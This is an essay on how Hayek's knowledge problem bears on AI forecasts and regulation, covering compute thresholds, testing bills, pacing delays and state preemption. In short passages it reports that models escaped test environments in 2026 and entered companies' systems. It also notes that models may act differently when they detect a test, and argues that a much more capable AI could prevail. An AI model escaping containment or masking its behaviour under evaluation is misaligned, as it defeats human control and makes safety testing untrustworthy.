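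The group's dates have also moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a lab's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. Nobody knows how long those tasks must be before AI can replace programmers. They added other methods and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they adopted the figure of 1.7, although even in their most aggressive model the chance of a speed-up that large had been less than 4 per cent.

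Good forecasters should get a surprise that big about one time in 25, so this could be bad luck, but Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong. They deserve credit for making predictions that events can contradict, and for acknowledging when events do. It's hard to say what would count against e/acc's forecast of a "technocapital singularity", which has no date.

The group's record also supports Hayek's distinction between patterns and particulars. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the 2025 forecasts in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Most of the descriptions had held up. For example, coding agents began to change programmers' work, as predicted, while AI personal assistants struggled to find users. But measurable quantities had moved at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure the group later revised to 75 per cent. The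 scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on one coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though, and descriptions leave more room for generous grading than numbers do.

A policy that makes sense only if AI replaces researchers in 2027 therefore depends on knowledge that nobody has, while one that makes sense as long as this might happen within several years requires only a prediction of the general pattern.

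Hayek's hostility to *The Limits to Growth* also doesn't automatically extend to warnings about AI. Critics of the report pointed out that when a metal runs short, its price rises and people look for substitutes, as the tin users did. No price reliably rises as the danger of an AI catastrophe grows, so the market may not prompt anyone to prevent it.

Someone who says there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone has no record of similar cases to count. Her number describes how strongly she believes it, and she probably can't defend 10 per cent against 20. If she presents it as a scientific measurement, she is pretending to knowledge. But anyone who has to decide what to do about AI relies on some estimate, even if he never states it. Someone who calls the risk negligible may mean that it is below 0.1 per cent. If so, he is claiming to know more than someone who puts it between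 1 and 30 per cent.

People who fear AI can also find some support in Hayek's ball game, because he specified players of about equal skill. In chess, two players with the same rating can each expect half the points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points above can expect 99 per cent. A spectator can then predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, if a machine far more capable than people pursued goals that conflicted with theirs, it would probably prevail, even if nobody could predict how.

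That is a pattern prediction, but it assumes that the gap in ability will be large and that the goals will conflict. The second assumption is especially uncertain. The models that got out of their tests in 2026 pursued their tasks recklessly, which is worrying, but they were still trying to do the tasks people had given them.

Hayek himself ended the lecture by warning that the striving to control society might make man "the destroyer of a civilization". He gave no date or probability, so he evidently thought people could know enough to warn of a catastrophe without being able to predict it in detail.

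### A laboratory experiment or a social one?

The accelerationists' best reply comes from the same lecture. Hayek said that in the physical sciences there may be "little objection to trying to do the impossible", and that over-confident people's experiments may even produce new insights. He thought over-confidence about society was more dangerous, because it is likely to give some authority a new power to coerce people. An accelerationist can argue that an engineer who trains a model is running the kind of experiment Hayek tolerated, since nobody has to buy the model. On this view, an official who stops her is using the kind of power he warned about, because a lab that defies a ban may face fines or worse.

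This is a strong argument against giving officials broad powers over AI research, but a weaker defence of whatever a lab does. Hayek was talking about people who try to do the impossible. They mostly just fail and do little harm, like a chemist trying to turn lead into gold. People worry about frontier AI because the labs may succeed. AI experiments also don't always stay in the laboratory. In 2026, the models entered several companies' systems.

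An accelerationist who is sure that releasing a model will do more good than harm is making a forecast about society, even if training the model is engineering. The effects of the release depend on how customers, criminals, employers and governments behave.

| Activity | What over-confident people may get wrong | Who suffers from the mistake | Who gains power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model in a sealed test environment | How the model works | Mainly the lab, if the seal holds | Nobody, or hardly anyone |
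| Releasing a very capable model | How people will use it | Customers and strangers | Perhaps its owner |
| Racing to build AI that can replace researchers | Whether anyone can control it | Possibly everyone | Whoever controls it, if anyone does |
| Enforcing a pause | What the delay costs, and when it will end | People whom the AI would have helped | The government |

Hayek worried about powers that people give to an authority, but AI could give its owner great power without any new law. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method. In that case, private researchers' overconfidence could give a government a powerful tool, which is close to the outcome Hayek feared.

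Building AI begins as the kind of experiment Hayek was willing to tolerate, but it fits that description less well as models grow more capable and more people depend on them. A compulsory pause is a more dangerous kind of experiment from the start, so its supporters have good reason to want narrow powers and a clear way to end it.

### What does ignorance support?

Both sides can cite Hayek's comparison of the policymaker to a gardener. Accelerationists can say that a gardener lets things grow, and their critics can say that he decides what to plant and where to put the fence. The comparison rules out planning every detail of AI development, but it doesn't settle what to do about an unfamiliar technology whose harms might spread beyond the people who develop it.

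When nobody can predict the results of an activity, some people think everyone should be free to try it, and others think everyone should hold back. Both views depend on an assumption about how good or bad the surprises could be. A presumption of liberty makes sense if bad surprises are usually small and good ones can be large, as with most new products, while a presumption of caution makes sense if a bad surprise could be far larger than any good one.

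Suppose a project brings a gain if it goes well and a loss if it goes badly. Someone who cares about the average result should go ahead if the chance of the loss is below

gain / (gain + loss)

If the loss would be ten times the gain, the project is worth the risk only if the chance of the loss is below about 9 per cent. If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Suppose people can say only that the chance is between 1 and 5 per cent. The project should then go ahead in the first case but not in the second, although people are equally ignorant in both. They would need a better estimate of the risk only if the loss were between 19 and 99 times the gain.

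Ignorance therefore supports neither presumption without at least a rough view of the stakes. For an AI that drafts letters or sorts photographs, the stakes favour liberty. If a project might cause human extinction, an accelerationist who accepts that the loss would be 1,000 times the gain has to show that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, and Hayek's account of complex systems gives her little reason to think she can. She could argue instead that stopping the project carries a comparable danger, such as a government using its control of AI to rule permanently. That fear is reasonable, but she would then be forecasting a catastrophe too, and would have to provide the same kind of evidence as the people she criticises.

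## Which ways of steering AI run into the knowledge problem?

The knowledge problem defeats some ways of steering AI and barely affects others, because each requires the authority to know different things. An official who collects accident reports has to know which companies to ask and what counts as an accident, but one who decides which AI research deserves public money has to know which ideas will work, which nobody knows. The table lists the measures in order of how much knowledge they require, from least to most.

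| Measure | What the authority must know for it to work |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Which companies to cover, what to ask, and whether the answers are true |
| General safety duties | Whether a company took the care it promised or should have taken |
| Capability tests | Which abilities are dangerous, and whether a test reveals them |
| Approval before release | All of the above for every new model, and how much risk its benefits justify |
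| A limit on pace | How fast is too fast, and what really slows progress |
| Direction of research and investment | Which ideas, companies and uses will turn out best |

Even a drastic measure can be simple to enforce. To enforce a ban on training any new model, officials would mainly have to find the data centres, but they would need to know far more to judge whether the ban did more good than harm.

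### Reports and safety duties

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, leaves most technical decisions to the labs. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check what they say. Hayek's argument gives little reason to object to this, since the people with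 the knowledge still choose the methods.

The weakness is that a company can promise very little. A lab that promises eight weeks of testing and does six breaks the law, while a rival that promises one week and does one complies. Officials can get by with little knowledge partly because the law requires so little of companies.

Publication may still put some pressure on the second lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The effect is limited to practices that recruits can see, which is another reason to disclose them.

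The European Union's AI Act places a broader duty on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Officials therefore must judge whether a developer has reduced a risk enough, which takes more knowledge than checking whether it kept its own promise. Even so, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

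Hayek's complaint that statistics lump together unlike things can also apply to an office that collects incident reports. Ten reports of "unauthorised access" might describe ten attempts to open a locked folder or ten break-ins at other companies, and a yearly total would not show the difference. Ziosi and colleagues include how incident reports are sorted among the choices that California has to get right early.

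### What went wrong with 10^26?

Even a reporting law has to identify the companies that must report, and in doing this legislators made a mistake about AI that they could have avoided with better information. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications).

Legislators chose this measure because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a developer can estimate the computation beforehand. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. A model with 500 billion parameters that reads 30 trillion tokens therefore takes

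6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

operations, which is just under the threshold.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. Those under 10^26 included models that had advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's figures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count includes the later stages of training, as SB 53's does. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models do exceed the law's 10^26 threshold. If he's right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company, but its duties for each new frontier model don't apply to the models below the threshold.

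The threshold relied on an unstated forecast that a given amount of computation would keep producing the same level of ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and a model takes 10^26 operations to train when the law passes, an equally capable one takes only about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. The right threshold therefore keeps changing, as the right numbers do in Hayek's examples of pigs and buses.

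Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which is also the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At the same rate of improvement, this tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress, or only about fifteen months if efficiency rises sixfold a year. The lower threshold would also cover more harmless models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

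But the knowledge that legislators lacked was held by a few people at Anthropic, not scattered among millions of people. They kept the figures secret for competitive reasons, as other labs do. If the law had required labs to report their training computation to a regulator, the regulator could have seen the mistake as it developed. So the threshold's failure is evidence for requiring disclosure as well as against writing a technical guess into a statute.

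Other ways of choosing whom to cover have different gaps. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a news story on ArcaMax. Officials can check revenue easily, and better algorithms don't make the test obsolete. But a lab with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell would not be covered. In the EU, the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which closes gaps but gives officials more discretion. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature must pass them.

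### Tests and permission to release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its terms.

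| Proposal | Who tests | When the government may block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |

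Capability tests mostly require general knowledge, which specialists can gather in one place, though a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Proposals differ on where those specialists should work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verifiers, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, and that competing verifiers will do better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies, in effect, that with only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry that doesn't exist yet. Competition would probably produce better tests, but about five labs may be too few customers to support many verifiers.

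Hayek's argument is much stronger against having an official decide whether to release a model. Besides considering test results, the official has to weigh the model's dangers against benefits that depend on what millions of users would do with it.

The proposals also differ in what happens when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose evaluators estimate a 1 to 20 per cent chance that a new model will help someone carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack, and can't narrow the range. The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator was satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show that the danger was foreseeable and imminent to block the model, and they probably couldn't, so it would go on sale. Neither bill would resolve the uncertainty, so the choice between them depends on the stakes.

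Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson stressed the bill's other requirements, including testing, publication of results and independent evaluation (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). After safety advocates objected, the company promised to rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

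American officials already use this kind of power. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. If the law included published tests and a right to appeal, it would improve on that practice by Hayek's standards, because labs would at least know in advance what they had to show.

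Approval also takes staff. If five labs each submit six models a year and a team needs four weeks for each model, the agency has 120 team-weeks of work a year, so it needs about three teams even if the models arrive at regular intervals. The Institute for Security and Technology says more generally that an approval requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. An agency that falls behind must either delay safe models or approve models it hasn't properly examined.

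The Daily Economy uses broadcasting as a warning, arguing that federal licensing of the airwaves left American television to three networks until cable grew outside the regulator's control. The regulator restricted cable in large cities for years, which if anything strengthens the argument. But it had only a limited number of frequencies to license. Any number of labs can pass a safety test, so requiring approval need not limit how many compete, unless the test is so expensive that only the largest can afford it.

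### How fast is too fast?

A regulator who wants to slow AI development has to know what determines its pace, and even the labs find that hard to work out. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, so that Anthropic could improve security and alignment.

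The delay will slow the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. Researchers have six more weeks to improve their methods before the training run starts, which makes up for most of the lost time.

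Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this for every model would achieve much more, though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice. AI that could replace the best AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

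| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to AI that replaces top researchers, 4 weeks to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposes making the longer wait law and letting an agency extend it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that even a 60-day wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

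An official who compared only the six weeks with the 14 days would have picked the weaker option. The exact figures are also unreliable, because the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts sharply during 2026. The difference between delaying one training run and delaying the use of every model is probably more reliable than the numbers. The two to three days also measure only how much later dangerous abilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its security, the delay may be worth far more than that.

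Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's proposals inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the proposals to slowing down to 85, when he wants the driver to stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Deciding to pause doesn't require knowing exactly where the danger lies, but resuming development safely requires knowing something about it.

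The SAFE AI Act is the first of the federal bills to address the pace of AI development directly. Hashim and colleagues explain that CAISI could hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. That leaves the regulator to choose what to measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs agree on a series of limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Labs would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with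 the same loss could differ a great deal in what they can do.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research. Officials could measure this more easily than capabilities, but the failure of the 10^26 threshold suggests that they would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

### A limit or a price?

A regulator who doesn't know the right limit still has to choose a policy, even if she chooses to do nothing. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1974) asked which works better when she doesn't know companies' costs, fixing a quantity or setting a price and letting companies decide how much to do.

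Suppose a regulator wants labs to test each new model before release. She expects that after ten weeks of testing, another week would cost a lab $10 million and be worth $10 million to the public, so ten weeks looks right. She can require ten weeks, or she can pay labs $10 million for each week and let them decide when to stop. The cost of another week rises by $1 million with every week of testing. Its value falls by $3 million, because the early tests catch the worst dangers.

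Suppose that every week costs $2 million more than she expected. A lab that must test for ten weeks still does so, but a lab that receives the payment stops after eight, when another week would cost exactly $10 million. The two missing weeks would have cost the lab an average of $11 million each and been worth an average of $13 million each to the public. Stopping early saves the lab $22 million and loses the public $26 million, so the outcome under the price is $4 million worse than under the requirement.

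If testing turns out to cost $2 million a week less than she expected, the lab tests for twelve weeks. The extra two weeks cost $18 million and are worth $14 million, so setting a price again leads to a result that is $4 million worse.

Weitzman's general result is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here Δ is the average advantage of the price over the fixed requirement. The variance σ² measures how far off her cost estimate is likely to be. C″ is how fast the cost of another week rises, and B″ is how fast the value of another week changes, which is negative when that value falls. If costs are 2 higher than expected a quarter of the time, 2 lower a quarter of the time and otherwise as expected, σ² is 2. With C″ = 1 and B″ = −3, Δ is −2, so the fixed requirement is better by $2 million on average.

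If the value of another week fell by only $0.5 million with each added week, Δ would be +0.5 and the price would be better. The lab would then use its own knowledge of its costs, as Hayek recommended, at little risk to anyone else.

In the formula, greater uncertainty about companies' costs (a larger σ²) makes the choice between prices and quantities matter more, but it doesn't change which is better. That depends on whether the value of extra precautions falls faster than their cost rises. Hayek's followers commonly assume instead that the less a regulator knows about companies' costs, the more she should rely on prices.

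An accelerationist can reply that the regulator doesn't know those slopes either. She only needs to know which is steeper, but in a new field even that may be a guess. Both options also start from her estimate that ten weeks is about right, so both fail if the true answer is fifty.

Catastrophic AI risk doesn't always call for fixed limits, even though a catastrophe does sudden, enormous harm. Suppose a disaster costing $1,000 million happens unless labs test for some critical number of weeks, and the regulator thinks that number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Each week of testing removes a twentieth of the risk and is worth $50 million, whether it is the first or the last. Because the value of another week doesn't fall, B″ is zero and the price is better than a fixed limit, provided the labs respond to it.

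If a rule-maker knew that the critical number of weeks was between 9 and 11, she should require 11. Weitzman's result therefore supports a fixed limit when people have some idea of where the danger begins, and capability tests are one way to find out.

### Choosing research and commanding companies

Hayek's argument is strongest when a government picks which technology to develop. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, which spent roughly $400 million over about ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning. The machines worked but had little commercial success, and the greatest advances in AI later came from neural networks. A small Canadian research programme under Geoffrey Hinton was backing neural networks from 2004, when few others were interested. The comparison shows the value of having several funders who disagree, but it doesn't show that public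 money is useless, since governments paid for much of both programmes.

State-backed acceleration can run into the knowledge problem just as regulation can. A government that subsidises one lab or one kind of chip has to know that the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere. A tax credit for all research requires much less knowledge, since companies still choose the projects and officials need only believe that research has benefits that companies can't charge for. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 falls between the two. It set aside $39 billion for chip factories, and officials chose which applicants received grants. They could defend the Act as insurance against losing access to Taiwan's factories, but they would still have to judge what that insurance was worth.

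Anyone who opposes incident reports because officials know too little should object even more strongly to a national programme that chooses which AI companies or technologies to back.

A command to a single company raises a similar problem. In late February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop its safety restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused. The department then called it a "supply-chain risk", a label officials usually apply to foreign adversaries.

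An essay on the dispute, *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance*, argues that Hayek would have opposed the demand because Anthropic's engineers know how the model fails, and a use can be legal but technically reckless. That seems right, but military officers also know things that the engineers don't, such as what they want the model to do and what other safeguards they have in place.

A buyer and a seller who can't agree can normally part ways, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another lab. By adding the label, it punished one company for declining a contract term, which fails Hayek's test that government should act through rules that apply equally to everyone. The essay also considers the best argument for the Pentagon, that a government responsible for defence shouldn't have to accept a private company's limits on what the armed forces may do. A general rule could address much of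 this concern, for example by requiring every military supplier to declare its restrictions before it signs a contract.

### Who may experiment with rules?

A federal law that stops states from regulating AI also steers AI development. Lawmakers who pass one have to assume that no state would find a rule worth having, or that the federal rule will be better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause in the draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

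Hayek's argument for many separate attempts also applies to AI regulation. If each rule has a 30 per cent chance of working well, five states trying independent rules have an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 30 per cent for a single federal rule. Others can then copy the successful rule. According to Ziosi and colleagues, New York and Illinois have already followed California with frameworks like its SB 53.

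The argument for an override is stronger for AI models than for most products. A lab usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules on training may in effect apply everywhere, including to people who had no vote on them. States also can't learn much from one another about preventing catastrophes, because a state that avoids one for five years may have been lucky. States can learn much more from one another about which reporting forms produce useful information.

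Congress seems to have moved away from uniform national standards. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, was meant to set them and avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version, like the other two bills, would leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, and Mowshowitz quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

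### Should legislators wait?

Dickinson's 2026 article in a Harvard law journal opposes nearly all new laws written for a particular technology. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it saw it as a threat. He also points to a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, while larger rivals could afford to comply.

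The 10^26 threshold is good evidence for his view that hurried technology laws are brittle. It went out of date within about a year, and a court applying ordinary negligence law would never have needed it. His argument also counts against the more ambitious parts of the federal bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a computing threshold written into the bill would be off by a factor of five when it took effect.

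But legislators don't necessarily learn more by waiting. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training computation until the company chose to publish the figures, which it could have kept secret for years. A reporting law would give later legislators some of the knowledge that Dickinson says they lack. It is also much less likely than a technical standard to go badly out of date, because it doesn't commit a government to any theory of which models are dangerous.

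When a law needs a numerical threshold, legislators could write a schedule for changing it into the law, instead of fixing it permanently or letting an agency change it at will. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a threshold that halved every year would be off by a factor of a little over two after two years, compared with nine for a fixed threshold. Labs would still know years ahead which models the law would cover.
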